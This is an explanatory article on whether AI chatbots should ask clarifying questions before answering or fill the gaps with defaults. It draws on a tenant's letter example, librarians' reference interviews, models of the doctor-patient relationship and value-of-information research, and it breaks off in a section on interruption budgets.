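# Should chatbots ask before they answer? Dialogical and transactional models of human-AI interaction

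## Two ways to respond to a request

A chatbot, or assistant, uses a large language model to reply to requests in ordinary language. People rarely write down everything a good reply depends on. The assistant can fill the gaps itself and answer at once, or it can find out more from the person before answering. Some designs combine the two approaches, and researchers disagree about which design serves people best.

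Suppose a tenant writes: "My landlord won't fix the heating. Write a letter saying I'll stop paying rent until he does." An assistant can write the letter in seconds, but whether the tenant should send it depends on things the request doesn't mention.

### What the request leaves open

One gap is that the tenant hasn't said where they live. This matters because tenancy law differs from place to place, and the letter announces a step with legal consequences. The tenant knows the answer and could give it in a word.

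The user's goal is less certain than it looks, because what they want to achieve with the answer may differ from what the request literally says. "Until he does" suggests that the tenant wants the heating back. But a tenant who has had enough of the flat may want a way out of the lease, and then a threat about rent could be the wrong letter. Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning*, describe how this gap between goal and request arises. A person starts with a goal, forms an intention that seems likely to serve it, and only then writes a prompt. Here the goal may be a warm flat, the intention is to put pressure on the landlord, and the prompt, which is all the assistant receives, asks for a letter.

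The request also rests on a background assumption, which is something the user or the assistant takes for granted, whether true or false. Here, the tenant assumes that withholding rent is lawful. Asking the tenant whether it is lawful would not help much, because the tenant either believes so already or has never thought about it. The assistant has to check the law, and it cannot do that until it knows which law applies. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue that assistants should learn to distinguish uncertainty that further searching can reduce from uncertainty that only the user can remove. In this case, the tenant has to supply the address and goal, but the assistant can look up the legal position.

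An underspecified request leaves out something the right answer depends on. In *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024) explain that the words of such a request do not determine the user's goal, so an assistant that has only the words must assign probabilities to several possible goals. They call a gap critical if it makes a high-quality answer difficult, and minor if it does not prevent one. The tenant's country is probably a critical gap, and the landlord's name is a minor one because the assistant can leave a blank for it. The researchers' automatic classifier found critical gaps in more than 23% of 600 English requests sampled from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chatbot conversations. This definition of underspecification fits the address and the goal better than it fits the belief about the law, which could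 be false even if the assistant knew exactly what the tenant wanted.

When people reword a question, they often add information they had left out. Wen and colleagues collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a deep research agent, a system that runs its own searches and writes a long report with citations. In 203 cases, someone reworded a question after seeing an answer, and in 176 of these the final question contained information missing from the original. Of those 176 originals, 45% lacked a limit of scope such as a place or period, 37% a precise technical term, and 33% a preference about the answer. The percentages are weak evidence because they come from only three people, but the tenant's missing country would fall under scope. The list does not include mistaken beliefs, but the method was unlikely to catch them because it recorded what people added, and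 someone who holds a false belief throughout adds nothing to correct it.

Companies that make assistants draw similar distinctions. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith separate a user's immediate desires from final goals and from "background desiderata", the standards a user expects without mentioning them. Background desiderata are preferences, such as the tenant's presumed wish for a letter that does not insult the landlord, whereas a background assumption is a belief and can be wrong. In February 2025 OpenAI stated an aim closer to the tenant's case, that its models should "understand the user's goals, clarify assumptions and uncertain details".

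### The two models

In the transactional model, the assistant treats the request as complete and answers it directly, filling in any missing details with defaults without telling the user. The tenant gets a letter that assumes a particular country, that the goal is to get the heating fixed, and that the tenant has a right to withhold rent.

In the dialogical model, the assistant draws out the user's circumstances, goals and assumptions before or while answering. It does this mainly by asking clarifying questions when the reply could change its answer. Librarians have long done the same in what they call the reference interview. In the tenant's case, a dialogical assistant would ask which country the tenant lives in and whether the tenant hopes to stay in the flat. It would also point out that the plan depends on a rule that neither of them has checked.

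Whether an assistant is dialogical or transactional depends on whether it asks or guesses, not on its tone or the length of the conversation. A curt assistant that asks where the tenant lives is dialogical, while a warm one that writes three letters in a row, each based on an unstated guess, is still transactional.

Communication theory uses the word "transactional" for nearly the opposite of what it means here. In Dean Barnlund's influential transactional model, published in 1970, communication is a continuous, circular process in which people create meaning, rather than a sender passing a message to a receiver. Rodríguez Muñoz, Ip and colleagues (2022) follow that tradition in *Interactivism in Spoken Dialogue Systems* when they recommend a transactional model for voice assistants. They mean a cooperative exchange in which both parties send messages at the same time and the system keeps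 adjusting to the user. Most of what they recommend would count as dialogical under the definitions above.

Engineers also use "transactional" in another sense. *Towards meaningful, grounded conversations with intelligent agents* (2020) applies it to systems that complete a task through clearly defined steps, rather than systems for casual talk. A booking system that asks for a date, a time and a number of guests is transactional in that sense, although it does little except ask questions. The "transactional orientation" in *Making the case for audience design in conversational AI* (2022) is closer to the meaning here, but it describes users who mainly want a task done quickly, and they may still need to be asked a question.

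No agreed source defines "transactional" and "dialogical" as a pair in the sense used here. The nearest pairing comes from teaching, where Potkalitsky and Martinsen's *Transactional vs. Conversational Visions of Generative AI in Teaching* contrasts AI as a generator of products with AI as a partner in thought. Srinivas, Xu and colleagues (2025), who built health-coaching chatbots, distinguish three styles in *Substance over Style*. The directive style keeps supplying solutions, the interrogative style gathers information through one-sided questioning, and the facilitative style guides people towards their own solutions. As the interrogative style shows, an assistant can ask many questions without holding much of a dialogue.

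### Policies for the tenant's letter

The simplest policy is to guess what the user means and answer without mentioning the guess. The tenant receives a finished letter with no sign of any doubt. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, describe this as an implicit commitment to one interpretation, which frustrates users and can endanger them when the interpretation is wrong. A wrong guess may not look like an error, since an assistant could accurately state the law of the wrong country. When Wen and colleagues removed details from research questions, the agents' reports met less of the original need, but their cited sources supported their claims about as well as before.

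An assistant can also answer and state its assumptions. It could write the letter and add that it has assumed the tenant lives in Ontario, wants to stay in the flat and may lawfully withhold rent. A tenant in Ohio can correct the first assumption at once, but is much less able to correct the last and may read it as reassurance. OpenAI's guidelines for its models have included "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate", according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* by the blogger thezvi.

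Wen and colleagues offer some evidence on how well stating an assumption works. They sorted the agents' responses to incomplete questions into Unaware (the agent answers without noticing the gap), Assume (it notices, states an assumption and carries on) and Ask (it stops and asks the user). In three of four conditions, the answers with stated assumptions lost more quality than the unaware ones, which shows that an agent can state its assumption and still guess badly. The result doesn't show that stating an assumption does harm, because the agents chose when to state one and, as Wen and colleagues suggest, the gaps they noticed may have been the worse ones.

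The assistant can also answer several readings of a request instead of choosing one. Saparina and Lapata train a model to do this in a fixed format that states each interpretation beside its answer. Asked to show "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", the model should return two database queries, one that applies the budget to both genres and one that applies it only to thrillers. The tenant might get one letter that presses for repairs and another that opens a negotiation about leaving. The format spares the user a round of questions, and it suits requests with a handful of readings. A separate letter for every jurisdiction would be impractical. Saparina and Lapata expect at most five readings, and suggest that clarifying questions may work better beyond that.

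Listing is also limited by what a model has learned. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the answers a question actually has from those a particular model has learned. Its example is "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model that has learned about only one of the films has no second reading to offer and no reason to ask. By the same reasoning, an assistant that has learned the rules on withholding rent in only one country could give a confident answer because it is ignorant of the rules elsewhere.

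The assistant can answer and then ask. A good response to the tenant would draft a letter that reports the fault and demands a repair by a certain date, then ask where the tenant lives, leaving out the threat about rent until the tenant replies. What the draft contains matters more than the order, because if the threat is already in it, the tenant may send the letter without reading the question. In *MTRAG-UN* (2026), a benchmark of conversations in which assistants answer from a set of documents, the model response depends on the number of options. With two or three, it briefly answers for each and then asks which one the user meant. With four to eight, it lists the options without answers and then asks. Where the options have no natural limit, it only asks.

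Finally, the assistant can ask and then answer. It could start with one question, such as "Which country or state do you live in?" The tenant then has to type a reply and wait for the letter, and each extra question adds to this burden, which the assistant has to weigh against what it stands to learn. Herlihy and colleagues place responses on a spectrum from answering directly, through hedging (several answers, each with its own condition) and clarifying, to interrogating, and they think no rational user would put up with unlimited interrogation. The line between clarifying and interrogating is a matter of convention. Herlihy and colleagues allow up to three questions in a clarifying response. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) allows one, in a reply of under 100 words, and classes anything with several questions as interrogation. An assistant that asked the tenant about both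 the country and the lease would therefore be clarifying by the first standard and interrogating by the second, which matters when comparing published figures on how often assistants ask.

A design is dialogical if the assistant asks a question, whether before or after its first answer. Stating an assumption or listing several readings falls in between, because the tenant can see the gap but the assistant doesn't try to close it. An assistant can also combine these policies. *AQuA* (2026), a dataset of ambiguous questions about images, is meant to teach models to choose among them as people do. People infer the answer when the context makes it clear, list the possibilities when there are few, and ask otherwise. The tenant's letter calls for a similar mixture. The two plausible goals are few enough to list, but it is easier to ask for the country, and the assistant can look up the law.

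### What does not count as a clarifying question

A refusal can resemble a question, since both withhold the answer. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* counts a response as a refusal only if it contains no follow-up question or request. The tenant can answer a question about the country and get the letter, but can do nothing with "I can't help with legal disputes." A chatbot can also be cautious about legal advice without refusing. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public document on how its models should behave, tells them to give legal information without definitive advice, and to add a short disclaimer or a recommendation to see a professional. That seems to allow a draft with a clear warning to check the law before sending it.

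Many replies end with a question that offers more work instead of seeking clarification. If a chatbot has written a letter for a tenant and asks, "Shall I also write to the letting agent?", the tenant's answer won't change the first letter. A single line can also do both. In one of OpenAI's approved examples, a user asks whether to buy a certain stock, and the assistant closes by offering to look up analysts' reports or to talk about what drew the user to the stock. The reports are additional work, while the user's reasons could change the advice. Some offers are useful, but others merely prolong the chat, and Askell and Carlsmith warn against attempts to "foster excessive engagement" that do not serve the user. Counting question marks would not distinguish between clarifying questions, useful offers and offers that merely prolong the chat.

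Some researchers also use "clarification" for a statement or question that the assistant never puts to the user. Tang and colleagues use it to mean a rewording of the request that fixes one reading, such as "Who voiced the snake in the 1967 animated film The Jungle Book?" The tenant's request with "in Ontario" added would be a clarification in their sense, even if the assistant had made up that detail.

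Rodríguez Muñoz and colleagues include memory of past interactions among their design principles. An assistant that has kept a note of the tenant's city may not need to ask for it, but it is still inferring the city rather than asking. The note is a better default than an uninformed guess, though it contains little about what the tenant wants from this letter. If the assistant relies on the note without mentioning it, a tenant who has since moved gets a letter based on the law at their old address and sees no reason to object.

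## What each model assumes about users

Whether an assistant should ask the tenant anything depends partly on how people behave when they want help: how much of their need they put into a first request, and how well they can spot and mend a bad reply. Librarians and doctors were arguing about this long before chatbots existed. Written out as premises, the argument for the dialogical model is:

1. First requests often misstate what a person needs, or leave part of it out.
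2. The assistant cannot reliably infer the missing part.
3. The user can supply it when asked.
4. The improvement in the answer outweighs the burden of the question.

The transactional model rests on a different picture of the user:

1. Users know what they want.
2. They can judge the answer they get.
3. They can correct a poor answer cheaply.
4. They owe nobody a reason for asking.

The dialogical argument fails if any of its premises is false, since a question is wasted if the assistant could have guessed the answer or the user can't give one. The transactional argument is more robust, because it doesn't require users to know what they want. Someone who can't describe the right letter may still recognise it on the screen, and correcting a quick draft may suit that person better than answering questions first. Evidence that people state their needs badly therefore doesn't settle whether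 chatbots should ask before they answer.

### How a need becomes a request

The reference interview began with a concern for readers who would never ask for help. In October 1876, Samuel Swett Green, who ran the public library in Worcester, Massachusetts, presented a paper at the founding conference of the American Library Association arguing that readers needed personal help as well as catalogues. According to Worcester Public Library's *Samuel Swett Green*, the paper formed the basis of modern library reference service. *Why Librarians Ask Before They Answer* (Goldin, 2026) recounts Green's observation that scholars and people of standing asked confidently for what they wanted, while schoolchildren and "modest men in the humbler walks of life" needed encouragement. Green therefore made it the librarian's job to start the conversation.

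Robert Taylor's *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* (1968) gave the practice a theory, based on long recorded interviews with librarians who served specialists such as engineers. A need begins as a vague dissatisfaction that the person probably can't put into words (the visceral need). It becomes a rambling description in the person's head (the conscious need), then a clear statement of the question (the formalised need). Finally, the person recasts the question to suit what they think the system can deliver (the compromised need). The tenant may have started out feeling cheated in a cold flat and ended with "write a letter" because chatbots are known to write letters. The librarian's skill is to work back from the compromised question to the earlier stages.

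In one of Taylor's examples, a request for a copy of the magazine *Aviation Week* turned into research for a company's proposal on commercial aviation. In another, someone who wanted to verify that a certain place existed turned out to need information on rat repellents. But Taylor doesn't count such cases, and librarians are likely to remember the surprising ones. He also chose special librarians partly because they handle substantive questions, so his evidence includes few people who only wanted to know the opening hours. The closest figure for chatbots comes from Herlihy and colleagues, who found critical gaps in more than 23% of sampled requests, which would make "often" mean a large minority. Their classifier would probably have missed the gap in the *Aviation Week* request, though, because its wording looks complete.

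*ASK for Information Retrieval* (Belkin, Oddy and Brooks, 1982) makes the stronger claim that people usually cannot specify what they need even if they try. People consult an information system after noticing that they don't know enough about a topic to deal with some problem, a condition the paper calls an "anomalous state of knowledge". Search systems of the time looked for the document most similar to the request, which makes little sense if a document sets out what its author knows and a request reflects what somebody doesn't know. The researchers turned people's accounts of their problems into networks of linked words, and judged intuitively that matching by similarity would suit only two of 35 people. They hadn't yet tested any alternative way of searching.

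Requests are also short for a less troubling reason. Clark and Brennan (1991) argue in *Grounding in Communication* that people in conversation try to minimise their combined effort. Saying something incomplete and letting the listener help often takes less effort than planning a perfect sentence. In one of their examples, a speaker who couldn't find the word for what was in a tree paused, and the listener supplied "tentworms". On this account, a terse prompt is sensible if the other party will ask about whatever is missing, but it works badly with an assistant that treats every request as complete.

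If the tenant left out the country to save typing, the chatbot will get it by asking one question. But if the tenant doesn't know what would help, asking them what they want may produce nothing useful.

### What the assistant can infer and the user can supply

How much an assistant can infer depends on the request and on what it already knows about the person. No assistant could have guessed rat repellents from a place name, but an assistant can make a fair guess at what most people want from a retirement toast. Taylor's librarians knew many of their regular clients well enough to tell what sort of response each one needed.

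Health questions are a harder test. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) summarises an earlier experiment in which language models assessed medical scenarios accurately when they received the scenarios directly. When laypeople acted out the same scenarios with the same models, performance fell by more than half, to the level people reached without a model. The paper attributes the gap to users struggling to provide the necessary context. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones probably infer more, but the conversation may contain nothing from which to infer a symptom the user never mentions.

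If people don't know what they need, it is unclear how they can supply the missing part. Taylor's solution is to ask them why they need it. His librarians found that people who could not define what they wanted could often discuss its purpose, and most of the librarians thought this question critical to a successful search. Belkin and his co-authors arrived at a similar design in a different way. In their proposed system, the user would write two or three paragraphs about the problem, and the program would use these to work out what kind of gap it had to fill. They remark that this is "old hat to reference librarians".

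Goldin describes a later version called neutral questioning, which the communication scholar Brenda Dervin and the library researcher Patricia Dewdney published in 1986. A librarian using it asks what situation prompted the question and how the answer will be used, rather than guessing at the topic. Dewdney's field research found that users got more helpful answers from librarians trained in the method. This is better evidence than Taylor's interviews, although it concerns trained people talking to other people.

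Factual details are easier for users to supply. Sayres and colleagues point out that laypeople looking for the cause of their symptoms may not know what to volunteer. But they can say whether a pain gets worse when they breathe in. The premise that users can supply what is missing looks safest here, because the assistant can identify which facts matter and the user only has to report them.

As for the burden, Taylor mentions studies in which ease of access mattered more to people choosing an information source than the amount or quality of its information. If chatbot users are similar, some will leave a careful questioner for a worse assistant that answers at once. Clark and Brennan add that the burden depends on the medium. Typing takes more effort than talking, and people try to do more in each turn when changing speakers takes more effort. Brennan notes in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations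 With and Through Computers* that people check their understanding in larger chunks in email and letters than in speech. That is a reason to put the questions about the country and the lease in one message. But combining questions has limits. Professionals who advise by text sometimes ask two things in a single question, and Sayres and colleagues report that laypeople find such questions harder to answer concisely.

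### Judging and correcting the answer

The best argument for answering first is that people can recognise what they want even when they can't describe it. Oddy had already built a search program, THOMAS, on this idea, which Belkin and his co-authors discuss with approval. THOMAS showed the user documents without needing a query, and used the user's reactions to adjust its model of what they wanted. A chatbot that drafts a letter and waits for the user's objections works in roughly the same way.

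Grounding theory lends this some support. For Clark and Brennan, two people have understood each other when both believe they have done so well enough "for current purposes". One common piece of evidence is a relevant next turn. A sensible answer to a question shows how the person answering understood it, so no separate check is necessary. A direct answer from an assistant can also show how it took the question, as long as any misreading is visible to the user. A tenant in Ohio will probably notice if the tenant's letter cites the Ontario statute by name, but has no such clue if it says only "under the law".

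Subramonyam and colleagues give a more general reason for doubt. They describe three gaps in using a language model: working out what the task should involve, putting it into words the model will respond to well, and knowing what to expect of the result. Planning a text gives the writer a standard to judge it by. People who only state a goal and receive a finished text skip that work, and may find it hard to say whether or how the model could do better. They may also fix on the first version and ask for small changes when a quite different one would have served them better. Subramonyam and colleagues base this on older research into how people fixate on early examples, and did not run an experiment with chatbot users. They accept that a direct request is reasonable when an adequate answer will do.

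A remark by one of Taylor's librarians suggests that even experts may not weigh conflicting evidence. The library gave chemists and engineers papers that reported conflicting values for the same property, hoping they would compare the methods and decide which value to trust. They were well qualified to do this, but the librarian guessed that only 1% did. Others took the first number on the pile, averaged them all, or chose whichever best fitted their own number. The 1% figure is one person's estimate from the 1960s.

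Correction is easy when the error is visible and the user knows what to change, as with a letter that is too long. It is harder when the user must read a long answer to discover that it rests on a wrong guess, and impossible when the user doesn't notice the error. Asking takes effort too. Clark and Brennan observe that speakers prefer to repair their own utterances, partly because a repair prompted by the listener usually takes extra turns.

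The claim that nobody owes a reason for asking is about what people are entitled to, so no experiment could refute it. Taylor hardly considers it. He says that librarians who skip the question about purpose assume that the inquirer knows what they want, knows more than the librarian, and understands how to search. He doubts all three assumptions, but a librarian might also skip the question because they think the reason is the inquirer's own business. This entitlement is a stronger objection to requiring an answer than to asking, and asking which country the tenant lives in isn't a request for a reason. The entitlement matters most for questions about purpose, which Taylor thought were the most valuable.

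### The comparison with doctors

People in medicine have argued about similar assumptions for decades. *Four Models of the Physician-Patient Relationship* (Emanuel and Emanuel, 1992) describes four ideal types of doctor, which differ mainly in what they take a patient's values to be. The paper illustrates the four types with a 43-year-old woman who has breast cancer, has recently divorced and has gone back to work.

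The paternalistic doctor assumes that doctor and patient share objective standards of what is best, selects information that will encourage consent, and has already asked the radiation therapist to come and talk to the patient. The informative doctor assumes that her values are settled and she lacks only facts, so this doctor gives her the options with their survival figures and carries out her choice. The interpretive doctor assumes that her wishes may be half-formed and in conflict. This doctor suggests that she wants to fight the cancer without giving up months of her new life to chemotherapy, then asks, "Do I understand you?" The deliberative doctor argues for what she ought to value, and recommends a clinical trial partly because it would help future patients.

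A transactional assistant, like the informative doctor, assumes that the person's aims are known and fixed. But it can act more paternalistically. An informative doctor would present the options to the patient, whereas an assistant that silently picks a jurisdiction and a goal has made those choices for the tenant. A dialogical assistant that asks whether the tenant hopes to stay in the flat resembles the interpretive doctor. It becomes deliberative only if it argues that staying is, or isn't, a worthwhile aim. An assistant can warn the tenant that withholding rent may be unlawful without being interpretive or deliberative, because even the informative doctor must give the patient the relevant facts.

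Emanuel and Emanuel's main objection to the informative model is that people are often unsure what they want, and can reflect on their desires and change them. This is a more basic problem than the badly stated needs Taylor describes, because the patient may not yet have a settled wish to state. The objection matters for decisions about chemotherapy, and perhaps about leaving a home, but much less for a request to convert a spreadsheet. They prefer the deliberative model overall but accept that the informative one may be right for a single visit to a walk-in centre, where doctor and patient, like user and chatbot in many conversations, have no continuing relationship.

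The comparison with doctors is less useful for questions about facts. All four doctors in the example already know the size of the tumour, the test results and the divorce, because somebody has examined the woman and taken her history. Even the paternalistic doctor needs that information. The models therefore bear mainly on questions about goals, and have little bearing on whether an assistant should ask for the tenant's country, which is closer to taking a history than to discussing values. A doctor can also order a scan, while an assistant often has only the user's account. Emanuel and Emanuel also warn that deliberation takes a good deal of the doctor's time, which someone has to pay for, whereas with a chatbot the main constraint is the user's time.

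### Hard cases

A pharmacist who asks for the half-life of a named drug fits the transactional model closely. The pharmacist knows what they want, can judge the answer, and would find a question about their purpose tiresome. But people who make precise requests don't always know exactly what they need. Taylor thought that people often ask very specific questions because they are ashamed to show their ignorance, and the request for *Aviation Week* was as precise as any. People who know a subject may also not know what material is available. One of his librarians described busy engineers who stopped by to ask whether there was anything beyond the three references they had, and whose question could grow into a major project. When a precise request is easy to fulfil, the assistant can fulfil it first and then ask, so that the pharmacist gets the half-life and can ignore the question.

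Novices who can't answer questions are a problem for the dialogical model. Many tenants wouldn't know whether their tenancy is "fixed-term or periodic", but they could probably say when they moved in and whether the contract gives an end date, so often the problem is how the question is worded. Rewording won't help Taylor's messenger, a researcher who is sent to the library by a vice president and may not know what the request is for. The librarian has to make an educated guess and find a tactful way to bring the vice president into the conversation. Someone asking a chatbot on behalf of an elderly parent may be in the same position, and the most an assistant can do is state its assumptions and suggest a question to ask the parent. Novices may also agree too readily. Emanuel and Emanuel worry that an overwhelmed patient will accept the doctor's values when the doctor presents them as the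 patient's own. A leading question from a chatbot, such as "You'd like to stay in the flat, wouldn't you?", carries the same risk.

An assistant can ask less when the user is in a hurry. One of Taylor's librarians said that an inquirer who announces "I need this in 30 minutes" has largely settled what form of answer they will accept and which questions the librarian can ask. Emanuel and Emanuel allow a doctor to act without informed consent when the delay might do irreversible harm. Still, some facts matter however little time there is. A parent who asks at night how much paracetamol to give a feverish child needs a dose that suits the child's age or weight. The assistant has reason to skip questions about purpose and background, but it shouldn't guess the child's age. It could ask, though a short table of doses would be quicker and would leave the parent to find the right line.

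The last case is someone who asks for X because they wrongly think X will solve Y. Programmers call this the XY problem. For example, a person might ask how to get the last three characters of a filename when they really want the file's extension. They know their goal but are mistaken about how to reach it. They are also badly placed to judge the answer, because the code will work on "photo.jpg" and fail only later, on "photo.jpeg", where it returns "peg". The transactional model does poorly here, but the assistant may not need to ask a question, since there are few other reasons to want those three characters. It can explain how to get the extension and mention why the original plan would fail.

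Only a question about purpose could have uncovered the reader's rat problem, but asking the tenant the same question would miss the possible mistake about the law. Sayres and colleagues note that experts talking to laypeople "reframe" a question that relies on a false assumption. An assistant could do that for the tenant after checking the rule on withholding rent.

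## When a question is worth its cost

The dialogical argument depends on questions improving answers by more than they burden users. One way to check this is to estimate what decision theory calls the value of information, which is how much better the expected outcome becomes if the assistant learns a fact before acting. The assistant should ask when that value exceeds the burden of the question. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to decision theorists of the 1960s and turns it into a procedure for language models.

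### The calculation

The assistant lists what the user might mean and gives each meaning a probability. It then estimates how good each possible response would be under each meaning and averages the results, weighted by probability, to get each response's expected value. The highest of these is the expected value of answering now.

Next, it considers a question. For each reply the user might give, it revises the probabilities and finds the response that would then be best. It averages the values of those responses, weighting each by the chance of getting that reply:

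Value of a question = (expected value of the best response after the reply) − (expected value of the best response now)

If the assistant could ask several questions, it asks the one whose value exceeds its cost by the most. If no question is worth more than its cost, it answers without asking.

Suppose an assistant already knows where the tenant lives and what the law says there, so only the goal is uncertain. It assigns a probability of 0.7 to the tenant wanting the heating back and 0.3 to the tenant wanting to leave. A letter that suits the tenant's goal is worth 10, and one that suits the other goal is worth 2. The units are arbitrary, as long as the cost of the question is measured in the same ones. Without asking, the assistant does best to write the letter about the heating, which has an expected value of 7.6. If the tenant's reply would make the goal certain, the assistant could then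 write a letter worth 10, so the question is worth asking only if it costs less than 2.4. The table shows how this limit changes with the situation.

| Situation | Expected value without asking | Ask if the question costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong letter is worth 2 | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6 | 2.4 |
| The tenant can fix a wrong letter at a cost of 1 | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 9 = 9.7 | 0.3 |
| A wrong letter does irreversible harm, worth −50 | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−50) = −8 | 18 |
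| One letter covers both goals and is worth 9 | 9 | 1 |

The probabilities are the same in every row, but the limit ranges from 0.3 to 18. An assistant that asks whenever it is less than 80% sure would ask in all four situations, whatever the question cost.

The second row assumes the tenant will notice a wrong letter. If the tenant notices only half the time, answering first is worth 8.65 and the limit rises to 1.35. The third row assumes the assistant has to send one of the two letters. If it can decline to act, and doing nothing is worth 0, the limit is 10. In the last row, the combined letter is better than asking whenever the question costs more than 1. A guess that the tenant can reliably fix for 1 would be better than the combined letter, because it is worth 9.7.

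A question is worthless if no reply would change what the assistant does, even when the missing fact matters a great deal to the user. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sweet factory planning its recipe. A change in the price of glucose syrup cuts the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best recipe stays the same, so the planner gains nothing by asking about it. The price of maltose does affect the best recipe, so asking about it has some value.

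### From calendars to clarifying questions

Researchers applied this reasoning to everyday software long before chatbots. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) sets out twelve principles for programs in which either the user or the software can take the initiative. One is to use dialogue to resolve important uncertainties, while considering that a question may bother the user needlessly. Horvitz illustrated the principles with LookOut, a Microsoft program that read an incoming email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It could do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment.

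Doing nothing is best when the probability that the user wants an appointment is low, and acting is best when it is high. Asking is usually best in between, because an unneeded question is less annoying than an unwanted appointment but more annoying than getting a wanted appointment without being asked. In an invented example, making an appointment is worth 1 if the user wants one and 0 if not, doing nothing is worth 0.4 and 0.8, and asking is worth 0.8 and 0.6. LookOut should then ask when the probability is between one third and three quarters.

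These thresholds depend on the user's situation. An unwanted appointment does more harm when someone is concentrating on another task, so the program should require stronger evidence before it acts. When someone is in a rush, failing to help does more harm, so the program should act on weaker evidence. LookOut let users set the values or the thresholds themselves. It also adjusted how long it waited before interrupting to the length of the email. If it couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week, much as an assistant might write a letter that serves both of the tenant's goals. Horvitz presents LookOut as a demonstration and doesn't measure whether these thresholds left users better off.

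LookOut only had to decide whether to ask if the user wanted help. A chatbot also has to choose among many possible questions. *Learning to Ask Good Questions* (Rao and Daumé, 2018) studies this problem using posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. In one example, someone wants help configuring the Ubuntu operating system. "What version of Ubuntu do you have?" is a good question because the person can probably answer it and the answer will probably help. The make of the wifi card is easy to supply but unlikely to matter. Asking whether the person runs a particular version on a particular type of processor is too specific, since "no" or "I do not know" would reveal little.

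Rao and Daumé's program took ten candidate questions from similar posts. For each question, it estimated how likely each possible answer was and how much more complete the post would be with that answer added, then multiplied the two and added up the results. They trained it on about 62,000 posts with the questions and answers that followed, and had pairs of experts judge the candidates for 500 other posts. In 27.7% of cases, the program's first choice was a question that at least one of the two experts had called the best, compared with 17.5% for random ranking and 25.2% for a similar neural network that scored each question directly. The program's lead over other neural networks was no longer statistically significant once the researchers removed the question that someone had actually asked. The experts seldom agreed on the single best question, which limits how well any program could score.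 Because the program only ranks questions, it doesn't determine whether even the best one is worth asking.

### Asking or being corrected

Language models can now estimate all the quantities in the calculation, though not always well. Dong and colleagues prompt a model for the probabilities, have it predict the user's reply to each multiple-choice or yes-no question, and subtract a fixed penalty per question. One test mixed a guessing game about animals, in which a right answer was worth 1, with medical diagnosis, in which it was worth 10. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and a penalty of 0.05 per question, the method scored 5.01, while the best rival scored 3.65 after tuning. With a penalty of 0.20, the method scored −0.96 because it still asked too many questions, while an assistant that never asked scored 0.

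That method assumes the conversation ends when the assistant answers. REVOIR, which Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) describe in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, also allows for users who correct a bad answer, as in the second row of the table. At each turn it works as follows:

1. A language model proposes five things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation so far.
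2. It drafts an answer and up to five questions.
3. For each question, it simulates the user's reply under each of the five meanings, revises its beliefs and estimates how good the next answer would be.
4. If the user can correct the assistant, it does the same for the drafted answer by simulating a correction under each meaning. It takes the chance of a correction to be one minus the probability of the likeliest meaning, which would be 0.3 for the tenant.
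5. It subtracts the costs and asks only if the best question comes out ahead.

The cost of a message depends on its length. In the main tests, an assistant message had no cost up to 100 words, and the cost then rose steadily, reaching 1 at 200 words. For user messages, the corresponding lengths were 50 and 100 words.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on ambiguous factual questions, with a language model playing a user who had one meaning in mind. When the simulated user could make corrections, REVOIR behaved as the theory recommends. With a small Llama model and the most generous word limits, allowing corrections reduced its questions per conversation from 5.6 to 2.6, with 1.3 corrections, and its answers were about as good. A rival method that asked until its confidence was high enough went from 3.9 questions to 9.9, because it could not factor in that a correction might be less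 of a burden than a question.

The answers improved only modestly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the small model scored 0.49 when it answered directly and at most 0.55 on its first attempt with REVOIR. There was little room for improvement, since even a model that rephrased the correct answer scored only 0.62. The benefit was clearer in a simulated kitchen, where an assistant prepared meals for users with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56% of new users' preferences. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR.

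One result supports the combined answer in the last row of the table. Asked "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?", Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite listed the actors from four versions. When it did some reasoning first, its direct answers scored higher than every method that asked questions, including REVOIR. But the scoring didn't penalise length, so it didn't account for the effort of reading three answers the user didn't want. That effort is small for a list of four actors but would be much greater for four legal letters.

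How much to rely on corrections depends on whether people make them. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues asked people to read the conversations as the user and say whether the final answer would have satisfied them. People agreed with the simulated user in 64 of the 71 cases where it accepted the answer, but in only 8 of the 18 where it rejected the answer. Several of the answers people accepted sounded satisfactory but conflicted with the meaning they were supposed to have in mind.

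Tang and colleagues found a related problem in Ask2Decide, their benchmark of planning tasks in which a person knows facts missing from the assistant's records. After a wrong plan, 43% of people's replies omitted the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of an ordinary simulated user's. A method that relies on corrections as good as a simulated user's will therefore guess too often instead of asking.

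### Interruption budgets

A simpler approach is to limit the number of questions. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) gave customer-service agents an interruption budget of one, two or three questions per task. Exchanges that company policy requires, such as checking a customer's identity, didn't count towards it.

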